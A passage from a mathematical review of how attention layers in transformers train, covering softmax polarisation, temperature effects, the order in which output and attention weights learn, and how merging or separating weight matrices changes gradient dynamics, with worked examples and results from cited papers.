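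The trained matrices then become associative memories, sums of the form $W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^\top$ in which $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how strongly $W$ links input $u_i$ to output $v_j$. If one such matrix is placed between fixed embeddings, the cross-entropy loss is convex in it, and each gradient step strengthens the links to outputs the model predicts too rarely. Bietti and colleagues use this to prove that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps on the population loss produce the induction head. The steps update the second output matrix, then the second key matrix, then the first key matrix.

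The restriction has different effects in the two layers. In the first, both factors of the output-value matrix are frozen, so what the head passes on never changes. In the second, freezing the value matrix alone costs no expressive power, since a random square matrix is almost surely invertible and the trained output matrix can compensate for it. Only the speed changes. In the notation of the one-head equations above,

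$$\dot W_{OV}=g\,\bar x^\top W_V^\top W_V ,$$

whereas a merged output-value matrix would follow $g\,\bar x^\top$. For a large Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance $1/d$, the eigenvalues of $W_V^\top W_V$ range from almost 0 to about 4. The model therefore learns some input directions up to four times as fast as a merged matrix would, and others hardly at all.

### Values and attention trained together

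Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, isolate what happens when the values are free. Their value-softmax model has $p$ tokens, a value vector $v_i$ for each, and a vector of scores $a$:

$$\beta=\sum_i s_iv_i,\qquad s=\mathrm{softmax}(a).$$

Both the values and the scores train without constraints. In the classification version, the loss is $\log(1+\exp(-\beta_*^\top\beta))$, where $\beta_*$ is the direction in which the output should point. Any attention pattern can bring this loss close to zero if the values grow large enough, so the task does not require sparse attention.

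Let $u_i=\beta_*^\top v_i$ measure how useful token $i$ is, let $\bar u=\sum_js_ju_j$ be the attention-weighted average, and let $\gamma=1/(1+\exp(\beta_*^\top\beta))$, which shrinks as the classification improves. Gradient flow gives

$$\dot u_i=\gamma\,\|\beta_*\|^2s_i,\qquad \dot a_i=\gamma\,s_i\,(u_i-\bar u).$$

The paper prints both equations with a minus sign at first, but its loss function and its later general form require the plus.

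A token that is more useful than average gains attention, and the more attention a token has, the faster its usefulness grows. Take two tokens with $u=(0.1,\,0)$, equal attention and $\|\beta_*\|=1$. At first both values grow at rate $0.5\gamma$, while the first token's score rises at rate $0.025\gamma$ and the second token's score falls at that rate. The first token then has more attention, so its value grows faster, which speeds up its gain in attention.

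The proof that this never reverses is short. For any two tokens,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{-a_j}-e^{-a_i}\right)=\frac{\gamma\,(u_i-u_j)}{\sum_ke^{a_k}},\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(u_i-u_j)=\gamma\,\|\beta_*\|^2(s_i-s_j).$$

Suppose that all scores start at zero and $u_i>u_j$. The first equation lifts $a_i$ above $a_j$, the second then widens the gap in usefulness, and neither gap can close again. If $\delta$ is the smallest initial gap and token 0 starts out as the most useful, it follows that

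$$\frac{s_j(t)}{s_0(t)}\le\frac{1}{1+\frac{\delta}{p}\int_0^t\gamma\,dt'} .$$

The integral grows without bound. If it were bounded, every $u_i$ would stay bounded, $\gamma$ would stay above some positive constant, and the integral would diverge, which is a contradiction. Attention therefore converges to a one-hot vector, with all its weight on one token. Varre and colleagues show that the integral grows like $\log t$, so the bound guarantees only slow convergence.

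They attribute the effect to the joint training of scores and values, not to the softmax alone. But if the values are frozen at unequal $u_i$, the first of the two gap equations still holds, and attention still moves entirely to the best token. Concentrating attention is then the only way left to reduce the loss, whereas with trained values it is unnecessary and happens anyway. Freezing the values therefore prevents small initial differences in usefulness from growing, and so prevents the sparsity that training adds when the task does not need it. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, this feedback can still operate in the second layer, where the output matrix trains, but not in the first.

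The strength of the effect depends on the loss. In regression, the counterpart of $\gamma$ is the remaining error, which vanishes fast enough for the integral to stay finite, so attention concentrates only partly. It concentrates more in problems that converge more slowly. The effect also depends on the normalisation. When a sigmoid is applied to each score separately, there is no average to subtract, and Varre and colleagues did not see the same polarisation.

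Their theorem covers a narrow setting in which the gradient always points along the single direction $\beta_*$ and every token has its own free score and value. A transformer computes both from shared matrices over many different inputs. Experiments on real architectures agree with the theorem qualitatively. When two language models with 7 billion parameters were matched in hyperparameters and compute, the softmax model had much sparser attention than the sigmoid one. Varre and colleagues also trained small classifiers on strings in which each token reveals the class on its own. Changing one token often flipped the prediction of a softmax model with one layer and one head, but did so less often once they added heads and layers. The values were trained in all these models, so neither experiment separates the effect of joint training from the softmax's other effects.

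### The softmax temperature

Fixing the temperature usually does not restrict what a model can compute. If the key-query matrix is free, $W_{KQ}$ at temperature $\tau$ gives the same scores as $W_{KQ}/\tau$ at temperature 1. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this in *Scan and Snap* to simplify their model by combining the usual factor $1/\sqrt d$, the embeddings and the key and query matrices into one matrix $Z$, whose entries are the scores between pairs of tokens.

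The two versions train at different speeds, however. Let a score be $s=bw$, where $b$ is fixed and $w$ is the trained weight. Then

$$\dot w=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-b\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s},\qquad \dot s=b\,\dot w=-b^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}.$$

The factor $b$ enters twice, because $w$ receives a smaller gradient and because a change in $w$ has a smaller effect on the score. With 64-dimensional keys, the usual scaling is $b=1/8$, so the score moves at $1/64$ of the speed it would if trained directly. Training a whole merged matrix at temperature $\tau$ with learning rate $\eta$ is the same as training it at temperature 1 with learning rate $\eta/\tau^2$, provided the starting weights are rescaled to match.

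This slowdown doesn't affect the value and output matrices, so the temperature changes how fast attention learns compared with the rest of the model, rather than only stretching the time axis. The square applies only to a merged key-query matrix under plain gradient descent. If the key and query matrices train separately from the same initial scores, they must start out larger, which increases their gradients, so the slowdown is only $1/8$. Adam, which rescales gradients to similar sizes, also gives about $1/8$ for a merged matrix.

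Zhang and colleagues name this factor as one reason for the slow rate in their convergence theorem. They divide the scores by $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of tokens. The excess loss after $T$ steps is of order $KD^4/(\eta T)$, where $K$ is the number of tokens that each output averages. Their experiment uses images cut into 81 patches, so $b$ is $1/9$ and the scores move at $1/81$ of the direct speed.

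A fixed temperature limits the model when the key-query matrix cannot compensate for it. In *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained softmax attention on in-context regression and found that each head scored an example $x_i$ against the query $x_q$ as $\omega\,x_i^\top x_q$, with a single number $\omega$. With one head, $\omega$ was about 0.52. With two heads, the values were about 0.13 and −0.13. If the key-query matrix were fixed to the identity, $\omega$ would equal the inverse temperature $1/\tau$. The one-head solution would then need a temperature of about 1.9, and the positive head of the two-head solution would need about 7.7, but no positive temperature could produce the negative head.

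Keys and queries of fixed length cause a similar problem. If they all have length one, scores lie between $-1/\tau$ and $1/\tau$, so one token among 100 can receive at most

$$\frac{1}{1+99\,e^{-2/\tau}}$$

of the attention. That is 7% at $\tau=1$ and practically 100% at $\tau=0.1$. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also breaks the equivalence, because at temperature $\tau$ the same scores need a matrix with $\tau^2$ times the squared norm.

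### The MLP, the output layer and the order of learning

Many analyses that simplify the output layer depend on that layer learning before attention does. *Scan and Snap* studies a single attention layer followed by a matrix $Y$ that turns the attended tokens into a prediction of the next token. The model has no positional encoding, and the sequences are very long. Tian and colleagues assume that $Y$ has a much higher learning rate than the score matrix $Z$. They can then treat attention as constant while they solve for $Y$, and insert the solution into the equation for $Z$.

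Under this assumption, attention moves towards tokens that occur with only one possible next token and, in the simplest case, away from a token such as "the" that occurs with many. Among the distinctive tokens, attention increasingly favours the one that appears most often with the current token. This process slows sharply at a time of about $2K\ln M/\eta_Y$, where $K$ is the number of possible next tokens, $M$ the vocabulary size and $\eta_Y$ the learning rate of $Y$. For $K=10$ and $M=1000$, this is about $138/\eta_Y$. Afterwards the leading token's advantage grows at most logarithmically. A logarithm increases by only a quarter between step 10,000 and step 100,000, so attention looks frozen before it has concentrated on a single token. The estimate of this slowdown relies on rough approximations, including a single common token and nearly constant normalisation.

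The result depends on the assumed speeds, since a faster output layer makes attention freeze earlier and leaves it more spread out. In synthetic experiments, raising $\eta_Y$ had this effect only after it exceeded about twice the learning rate of $Z$. A hidden temperature can push the ratio well past that level. With a merged matrix and $b=1/8$, equal nominal learning rates make $\eta_Y$ 64 times the learning rate of $Z$ once $b$ is absorbed into $Z$. Tian and colleagues also trained one-layer and three-layer transformers with the usual weight matrices on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then stopped changing. This supports the overall pattern, but not the formula for when attention stops changing.

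An analysis without a nonlinear MLP can be correct for its own model and still miss part of how attention changes during training. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes a nonlinear MLP and predicts that attention first becomes sparse, while the model learns the most salient tokens, and then spreads out again as it learns less salient ones. With a linear MLP, attention only becomes sparser.

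*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) derives the order from the size of the initial weights. Its one-layer model has separate key, query and value matrices and a nonlinear MLP, all initialised at a small scale $\varepsilon$. The attention scores are then of size $\varepsilon^2$, so attention is almost uniform. The largest weight-dependent term in the loss is the product of the value matrix and the two MLP layers, which has size $\varepsilon^3$. The key and query matrices first appear in terms of size $\varepsilon^5$, so their gradients are about $\varepsilon^2$ times the size of those for the value and MLP weights, or about one ten-thousandth when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

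During this first stage the value matrix aligns with one direction set by the data, provided that the weights satisfy certain sign conditions, which Chen and Luo check by experiment. In the second stage the key and query matrices start to move and, once normalised, approach low-rank matrices. The paper proves that the key and query matrices start to move late, but its analysis of the second stage assumes that the other weights have almost settled.

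#### Training everything at once

Yang and colleagues need no such assumption in their analysis of word co-occurrence, because they train attention and the MLP layer together. Half of their training texts contain both target words, and the other half is split equally among texts with only the first, only the second, and neither. Every text also contains one common word, like "the", and some irrelevant words.

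Early in training, attention is nearly uniform, and the model's output is roughly the sum of a contribution $G$ from each word in the text. Suppose each target word contributes 1, the common word contributes −1.5, and the irrelevant words contribute nothing.

| Target words in the text | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | Yes |
| One | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | No |
| Neither | −1.5 | No |

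So the model can classify every text correctly without learning any attention pattern, which explains the first of the two training phases. That phase lasts for a time of order $1/m$, up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the width of the attention matrices. The loss is still large at the end because the outputs are close to zero. In the second phase, each target word attends more to the other target word and less to the common word. The value matrix also makes the two target words more alike, and both changes push the outputs further from zero. To show that the loss falls on all examples, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradients of different examples stay comparable in size, so no group of texts lags far behind.

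This is the strongest evidence of the four that the order can arise without being imposed, although the setting makes that order more likely. Uniform attention is good enough to classify the texts, and the attention weights start smaller than the MLP weights.

#### A task that needs attention

Uniform attention is not enough for the symbol-detection task of Han and Ghoshdastidar, because a target that occurs once in a string of 100 symbols receives only 1% of the attention. They prove that no fixed attention pattern with one head works for every target. They also prove this for up to about $\sqrt d$ heads when the output weights are bounded, where $d$ is the size of the alphabet. Fixed attention works with $d$ heads, each devoted to one symbol. Fixed output weights fail for at least one target, no matter how long attention is trained.

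Their three-phase plan works because the output weights change first. With uniform attention and zero output weights, the first step gives each symbol a weight proportional to its average share of the positive strings. Every positive string contains the target, so the target gets the largest weight. The attention gradient distinguishes the target from other symbols only after this step. The three-step proof of Bietti and colleagues works for the same reason, since the correct successor of a repeated trigger is always in the context, while other characters may not be.

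Han and Ghoshdastidar then compared training plans on six tasks, with 50 random starts each. In the table, A stands for attention, O for the output layer, and an arrow separates phases. Every phase before the last is a single step, except on the AND task, where attention was trained for several steps.

| Training plan | One symbol | Either of two (OR) | Both of two (AND) | Even pairs | In-context bigrams | Regression (test loss) |
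|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| O only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| A → O | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| O → A → O | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The first five columns of results show test accuracy. On five of the six tasks, the three-phase plan matched joint training, while single-layer training and the attention-first plan did not. On AND, training attention alone did as well as the three-phase plan. The AND model has four heads because one head cannot express the task. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that, with random output weights, at least one of the four may favour a target symbol from the start, so its attention would immediately receive a useful gradient. If they are right, the training order matters less in wider models, which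 is a reason for caution about applying it to large transformers.

The three-phase plan also differs from ordinary training in its details. For $d=50$ and a target loss of 0.1, the theorem requires an attention step size above 16,000. In joint training on the one-symbol task, the target's output weight overshoots and then falls while attention concentrates. This cannot happen under the three-phase plan, which freezes the output layer during the attention step. On even pairs, where the model must tell whether two kinds of change between neighbouring letters occur an even number of times, the output layer led only briefly and attention levelled off first.

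Two-layer models learn in a similar order. When Bietti and colleagues froze different matrices for the first 300 iterations, training the key matrices achieved nothing until the second output matrix had learned its associations. The second layer's key matrix was also easier to learn before the first layer's than after it. They removed the linear layer for this experiment, which rules out an effect found in their full model, where that layer and the second output matrix eventually interfere with each other and slightly degrade what each has stored.

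These results make it reasonable to assume that, in a small model with small initial weights, the output layer starts learning before attention does. They give much less support to the stronger assumption that the output layer finishes learning before the attention weights start to change. *Scan and Snap* and the second stage of Chen and Luo rely on that stronger assumption to treat one set of weights as constant.

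### Restrictions copied from trained weights

A theorist can train a fuller model, see which weights matter and fix the rest, instead of choosing a restriction for mathematical convenience. He et al. did this for in-context regression with five-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. They trained one layer of softmax attention with Adam for 500,000 steps, starting from ordinary random weights.

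In every head, the part of the key-query matrix that compares inputs became a multiple $\omega$ of the identity, and the part that compares labels with inputs went to zero. The output-value matrix passed on only the labels, multiplied by a number $\mu$. A head has 144 weights in its four matrices, of which the products contain 36 entries that affect the prediction. The observed pattern reduces these to two, so a model with $H$ heads has $2H$ free numbers:

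$$\hat y_q=\sum_{h=1}^H\mu_h\sum_i\frac{\exp(\omega_h\,x_i^\top x_q)}{\sum_k\exp(\omega_h\,x_k^\top x_q)}\,y_i .$$

He and colleagues then derive an approximate loss in these $2H$ numbers and use it to explain further regularities: in each head $\omega$ and $\mu$ have the same sign, the $\mu$ values sum to about zero, and all active heads have nearly the same $|\omega|$. With two heads, the prediction is the difference between two weighted averages, and for small $\omega$ it is close to one gradient step on centred inputs.

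But the reduced model cannot explain why the matrices become diagonal, because it has no off-diagonal entries. It also leaves out the early part of training, before the pattern forms. He and colleagues have better evidence than most for the later part, since they recorded the matrices throughout training and saw the pattern appear early and persist. The recordings also show that $|\omega|$ first rises and then falls to its final value, which the trained weights alone would not have shown.

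Zhang and colleagues offer weaker evidence for setting the nearly unchanged blocks of their weight matrices to zero, because they show the matrices only after the loss had converged. Setting these blocks to zero and starting all remaining weights from zero greatly simplifies training, reducing it to three numbers. One scales the value matrix, and the other two raise the scores of relevant positions and lower those of irrelevant ones.

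A small example shows what can go wrong. Take two weights, both starting at zero, and the loss

$$L(w,z)=\tfrac12(1-w-z)^2+\tfrac12z^2 .$$

The minimum is at $w=1$, $z=0$, so after training $z$ looks as if it had never moved. In fact, gradient flow gives

$$z(t)=\frac{e^{-0.382t}-e^{-2.618t}}{\sqrt5},$$

which rises to 0.27 at $t\approx0.86$ before it returns to zero. If $z$ is fixed at zero instead, $w$ still converges to 1, but at a different rate. The prediction error $1-w-z$ at $t=5$ is 0.007 in the restricted model and 0.041 in the full one, about six times as large. The restriction gives the right final weights and the wrong speed.

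In a nonlinear model, a block that moves temporarily could also change which solution training reaches, for instance by giving one head an early advantage over another. Matching final weights therefore support claims only about where training ends in the runs examined. Claims about a convergence rate or a sequence of phases need evidence from the whole run, such as the recordings of He and colleagues, or a proof that the gradient of the fixed blocks stays at zero.

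## Merging weight matrices or training them separately

Merging the key and query matrices does not reduce the expressive power of a full-rank head. But gradient descent updates a product of two matrices differently from a single matrix, even when each matrix is a single number.

Let $w$ be a weight with target $s$ and loss $\tfrac12(s-w)^2$. If $w$ trains directly from zero, gradient flow gives $\dot w=s-w$, and $w$ reaches half of its target at $t=\ln2\approx0.69$, whatever the target. Now write $w=uv$ and train the two factors, both starting at 0.01. They stay equal, and

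$$\dot w=(u^2+v^2)(s-w)=2w\,(s-w).$$

The weight now changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it hardly changes at first. It reaches half its target at $t=\ln(s/w(0)-1)/(2s)$, a time that depends strongly on $s$.

| Time to reach half of the target | $s=1$ | $s=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, starting at 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Product of two factors, starting at 0.0001 | 4.6 | 15.6 |

Suppose a model has to learn both weights. With direct training, the total loss falls in one smooth curve. With factors, it falls from 0.53 to 0.03 around $t=4.6$, stays there, and then falls to zero around $t=15.6$, even though the task and the functions that the model can compute are the same.

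The effect occurs only if the products start small and their factors are similar in size. If both products start at 0.1, the weight with the smaller target reaches half of it first, at time 0.8, and the other weight does so at 1.1. Gradient flow keeps $c=u^2-v^2$ constant, and $\dot w=\sqrt{c^2+4w^2}\,(s-w)$. If $u$ starts at 1 and $v$ at 0, the times are 0.68 for the smaller target and 0.60 for the larger, almost the same as in direct training.

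### One loss drop or many

Zhang, Singh and colleagues make this comparison for a whole attention layer in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025). They use the in-context regression task that Ahn and colleagues analysed. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_n,y_n)$ and a query $x_q$, and has a true weight vector $w$. The covariance matrix $\Lambda$ of the $D$-dimensional inputs has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_D$.

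The model is one layer of linear attention with $H$ heads. Some blocks of its weights are unnecessary for the task and remain at zero if they start there. The rest give the prediction

$$\hat y=\sum_{h=1}^H v_h\,\beta^\top U_h\,x_q\quad\text{(merged)},\qquad \hat y=\sum_{h=1}^H v_h\,(\beta^\top k_h)(q_h^\top x_q)\quad\text{(separate)},$$

where $\beta=\frac1N\sum_n y_nx_n$ is the correlation between inputs and labels in the prompt. Each head has one value weight $v_h$. In the merged form, its key-query matrix contributes a full block $U_h$. In the simplest separate form, that block has rank one, the product of a key vector $k_h$ and a query vector $q_h$. With at least $D$ heads, both forms can compute the same functions.

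#### Merged weights

The merged prediction is linear in the $D^2$ products between entries of $\beta$ and $x_q$. The layer is therefore equivalent to a two-layer linear network with these products as its input, and results about such networks apply to it. The fixed points of training are the point where all the weights are zero, which is unstable, and a set of points that all attain the lowest possible loss.

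From a small start, the loss stays on a plateau and then falls once. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance one, and the starting weights are tiny, there is an exact solution. The prediction is $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$ with

$$\sigma(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt D\,t}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt D\,t}-1\right)+\sqrt D/w_0^2},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial norm of a layer of the equivalent network and time is in units of the training time constant. For $D=4$, $N=31$ and $w_0=0.01$, $\sigma$ reaches 10% of its final value at $t=1.9$ and 90% at $t=3.0$. Nearly two thirds of that time passes before anything visible happens.

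The merged model still multiplies $v_h$ by $U_h$, and this product causes the plateau. There is only one drop because all directions share the same value weight. In the scalar example, suppose $w_1=va_1$ and $w_2=va_2$ have targets 1 and 0.25, and the vector $(a_1,a_2)$ initially points towards the targets. If $v$ and this vector both start with length 0.01, both weights reach half their targets at $t=4.5$. A small random start soon comes close to this situation, because the vector grows fastest in the direction of the targets.

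#### Separate weights

A head with separate rank-one weights has its own value weight and can learn only one direction. The number of distinct functions at which training can stop rises from two with merged weights to $2^D$ with separate ones, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. In four dimensions there are 16 such functions, but training from a small initialisation visits only five of them. It starts with no eigenvectors and adds them one at a time in order of eigenvalue, largest first.

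At the $m$th stop, the loss is

$$L_m=\sum_{d=1}^D\lambda_d-\sum_{d=1}^m\frac{\lambda_d}{1+\frac1N\left(1+\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k}{\lambda_d}\right)}.$$

Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated the case $D=4$ with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples per prompt. The plateaus of six runs from different random starts closely matched the formula, which gives these values:

| Eigenvectors learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with very long prompts |
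|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

Each plateau corresponds to principal component regression with a different number of components. With long prompts, a model that has learned $m$ eigenvectors predicts $w^\top\sum_{d\le m}e_de_d^\top x_q$. It projects the query onto the first $m$ principal components of the inputs and applies linear regression to the projection. Suppose that in the eigenvector basis the true weights are $(2,-1,3,1)$ and the query is $(1,1,1,1)$, so the right answer is 5. The predictions on successive plateaus are 0, 2, 1, 4 and 5. The second component makes this prediction worse, although it lowers the average loss.

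The components come from the training distribution and are stored in the weights, whereas a statistician would normally compute them from the data at hand. The resemblance would therefore not hold for a prompt whose inputs vary in unusual directions.

The time spent on each plateau follows from a single equation. While a head learns an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its key and query vectors point along that eigenvector and have the same length as its value weight $v$, which obeys

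$$\dot v=\lambda^2v^2-\lambda^3\left(1+\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_k/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5 .$$

At first only the $v^2$ term matters, so escape from a small start $v_0$ takes about $1/(\lambda^2v_0)$. From the same start, the direction with eigenvalue 0.1 takes 16 times as long as the one with 0.4. Dividing the starting weights by ten makes the plateaus of the separate model ten times as long. In the merged model it only adds a fixed delay, because the escape time grows like $\ln(1/w_0)$.

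The fixed points are proved, but the path between them is less certain because the scalar equation assumes a form for the weights based on simulations and partial derivations. The equation's solutions closely match the simulated value weights.

#### Rank, starting scale and softmax

Separate training behaves more like merged training as the rank of the heads increases, and real heads have rank above one. A head of rank $R$ has $R$ key-query pairs but only one value weight. Once that weight has grown, it speeds up the remaining pairs in the head, so they leave zero with little or no delay. In simulations with $D=8$, rank-one heads gave eight long plateaus, rank-two heads four, and rank-four heads two. The long plateaus occurred when the number of learned eigenvectors was a multiple of $R$ (the paper's wording reverses the division). If this pattern carried over to a model of width 768 with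 12 heads of rank 64, there would be 12 long plateaus instead of 768.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that all the plateaus shortened as the initial scale of the weights grew. At the largest scale, both models had a smooth, roughly exponential loss curve. The researchers note that the scales used in practice often lie between the two extremes, where the loss curves look like a mixture of both.

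They also repeated the four-dimensional experiments with the softmax restored. Merged weights again gave one abrupt drop, and separate rank-one weights gave several, with phases of much slower training between them. This is good evidence that the contrast does not come from linear attention alone, though the test was small, covered only one task, and is not supported by a theorem.

### How separate training rescales the gradient

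The factor $2w$ in the scalar example has an exact counterpart for matrices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy derive it for both the output-value and the key-query pair. Take the first, write $W=W_OW_V$, and let $G$ be the downhill direction of the loss with respect to $W$. A merged matrix follows $\dot W=G$. Separate matrices follow

$$\dot W_O=G\,W_V^\top,\qquad \dot W_V=W_O^\top G .$$

From these equations, $W_O^\top W_O$ and $W_VW_V^\top$ always change at the same rate:

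$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_O^\top W_O\right)=W_VG^\top W_O+W_O^\top G\,W_V^\top=\frac{d}{dt}\left(W_VW_V^\top\right).$$

The balance condition for keys and queries is $W_KW_K^\top=W_QW_Q^\top$, which generalises the scalar condition $u^2-v^2=0$. If it holds at the start of training, it continues to hold.

Under balance, the size of each factor follows from the product, since $W_OW_O^\top=(WW^\top)^{1/2}$ and $W_V^\top W_V=(W^\top W)^{1/2}$. The product rule then gives an equation in $W$ alone:

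$$\dot W=G\,(W^\top W)^{1/2}+(WW^\top)^{1/2}\,G .$$

Separate training therefore behaves like merged training with a preconditioner that depends on the current weights. If $W$ has singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$, the part of the gradient that links the $i$th output direction to the $j$th input direction is multiplied by $\sigma_i+\sigma_j$. With singular values of 3 and 0.1, the multipliers are 6, 3.1 and 0.2. Training is fastest along directions that are already strong, and a part of the gradient for which both singular values are zero produces no update. The rank of the product never rises, so a narrow head keeps its rank limit.

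The multipliers double when $W$ doubles. From this, Vashisht and Ramaswamy infer that separate training closely resembles merged training with a learning rate that rises over time. This description is accurate when all the relevant singular values are similar. It does not account for the staged learning in the regression task, because differences between directions cause the stages, and a common learning rate speeds up every direction equally.

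Randomly initialised matrices do not satisfy the balance condition exactly. The mismatch stays constant during gradient flow, so it matters less if the weights grow well beyond their starting size. If they stay close to that size, the correction can be wrong, as in the scalar example where the factors start at 1 and 0.

### How sharply attention concentrates

The preconditioner also changes how much attention a model learns to give useful tokens. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained four versions of a one-layer softmax model, with the key-query and output-value pairs each either merged or separate. Their synthetic sequences belong to four classes, each with its own next token. Every class has ten distinct tokens that identify it, and all classes share ten common tokens. In the sentences "cat sat on the mat" and "dog sat on the rug", "cat" would be distinct and "sat" common.

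All four versions reached an average loss of at most 0.001 over five random starts, so their predictions were nearly perfect. The two versions with a merged output-value matrix mostly combined confident predictions with strong attention to distinct tokens. The version that trained both pairs of matrices separately often predicted correctly while attending weakly to those tokens. Raising the learning rate of the key and query weights moved attention towards the distinct tokens in every version without reducing accuracy.

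#### Attention held fixed

To find the cause, they fixed the share $\alpha$ of attention on distinct tokens and trained only the output-value weights. They then measured how much the loss would fall if $\alpha$ rose by 0.005, which indicates how strongly training would push attention to sharpen.

With separate output-value weights, the loss came close to zero even at $\alpha=0.2$. Some incentive to sharpen attention remained for about 100 epochs, but it faded quickly once $\alpha$ reached 0.4. With a merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and the incentive lasted over a much wider range. The separate output weights solve the problem before there is much incentive for attention to change.

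This seems to contradict the scalar example, in which the factored weight was slower. The two results are consistent because the multiplier $2w$ is below one while $w$ is less than a half and above one afterwards. Regression from a tiny start is in the slow range for most of training, whereas a classification loss keeps pushing the output weights up and soon takes them into the fast range. The effect of separate weights on attention therefore depends on the size of the starting weights and on the loss, and separate weights do not always make attention more diffuse.

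#### The growth laws

For the case where both pairs are merged and start at zero, Vashisht and Ramaswamy reduce training to two numbers. They assume orthogonal distinct tokens and common tokens that average out to zero. Let $\mu$ be the scale of the output-value matrix and $q$ the lead of distinct tokens over common ones in attention score. With $M$ classes, $b$ distinct tokens per class, and $m$ distinct and $n$ common positions in each sequence,

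$$\dot\mu=\frac{\eta_{OV}\,\alpha}{b\,(e^{\alpha\mu}+M-1)},\qquad \dot q=\frac{\eta_{QK}(M-1)\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu}{Mb^2\,(e^{\alpha\mu}+M-1)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{m\,e^q}{m\,e^q+n}.$$

Here $\eta_{OV}$ and $\eta_{QK}$ are the learning rates of the two matrices. The exponential in the first equation slows $\mu$ down as the predictions improve, so $\mu$ grows like $\log t$. Dividing the second equation by the first removes the time variable:

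$$\frac{dq}{d\mu}=r\,\frac{M-1}{Mb}\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu,\qquad r=\frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}.$$

As long as $\alpha$ stays away from one, $q$ grows like $r\mu^2$ and therefore like $r\log^2t$. The equation can also be integrated exactly:

$$q+\frac mn\left(e^q-1\right)=r\,\frac{M-1}{2Mb}\,\mu^2 .$$

Once attention is nearly saturated, the exponential on the left-hand side dominates and $q$ grows only like $2\log\mu$, so the $\log^2t$ law describes the phase when attention is still forming.

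The exact relation also gives the attention at any chosen loss. With $M=5$, $b=50$, $m=5$ and $n=50$, the values in the paper's simulations, distinct tokens start with 9% of the attention.

| Learning-rate ratio $r$ | Attention on distinct tokens when the loss is 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 100 | 98% |

All three models predict equally well. As in *Scan and Snap*, a fast output layer leaves attention spread out. The simulations show the same contrast, with attention nearly uniform at $r=0.01$ and almost completely concentrated at $r=100$.

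These laws need the correction before they apply to separate weights. With both pairs separate, the zero start is a fixed point, so the weights never change. If the weights instead start small and balanced, in the same patterns as the merged solution, the preconditioner multiplies $\dot\mu$ by a constant times $\mu$ and $\dot q$ by a constant times $q$. Then $dq/d\mu$ is proportional to $(1-\alpha)\,q$, and before saturation the lead in attention score grows exponentially with $\mu$ instead of quadratically. A higher $r$ still gives sharper attention, but the $\log^2t$ rate no longer holds.

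#### Tests on annotated text

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then tested three text tasks in which the relevant words are known from annotations or grammar: SQuAD (questions about a passage), subject-verb agreement and HateXplain (hate speech). They compared a single learning rate for all weights with a higher rate for the key and query weights, which was 20 times as high for SQuAD, 100 times for subject-verb agreement and 30 times for HateXplain. The last two columns give the percentage of examples in which more than half of the attention fell on relevant tokens.

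| Task and model | Test score, common rate | Test score, faster keys and queries | Focused attention, common rate | Focused attention, faster keys and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 6 layers | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.7 | 43.0 |
| Subject-verb agreement, 1 layer | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.7 | 76.9 |
| HateXplain, 1 layer | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0.0 | 43.5 |
| HateXplain, 2 layers | 58.1 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| HateXplain, 4 layers | 57.8 | 58.5 | 8.9 | 12.9 |

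The test scores hardly change while attention becomes much more focused, as the theory predicts. On HateXplain the gain in focus shrinks from 43.5 points with one layer to about 5 with two and 4 with four, so depth may weaken the effect, although the models also differ in other dimensions. Every comparison in the table changes a learning rate, and none compares merged with separate weights, so the only evidence that merging itself has an effect comes from the synthetic task.

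### Which solution training favours

When many weight settings fit the training data, the parameterisation can determine which one training approaches. Sheen, Chen and colleagues prove such a result in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024). Their model sorts sequences into two classes and is trained with an exponential loss. A fixed linear output scores every token, and attention has to select the best token in each sequence.

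Because softmax weights never reach exactly zero, the loss keeps falling as the key-query matrix $W$ grows, and its norm tends to infinity. The question is in which direction it grows. Write $x_{i*}$ for the best token of sequence $i$, $x_{il}$ for the others and $z_i$ for the query. Training approaches the direction of the smallest matrix that separates the tokens by a fixed margin:

$$\min_W\|W\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad (x_{i*}-x_{il})^\top W z_i\ge1\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } l .$$

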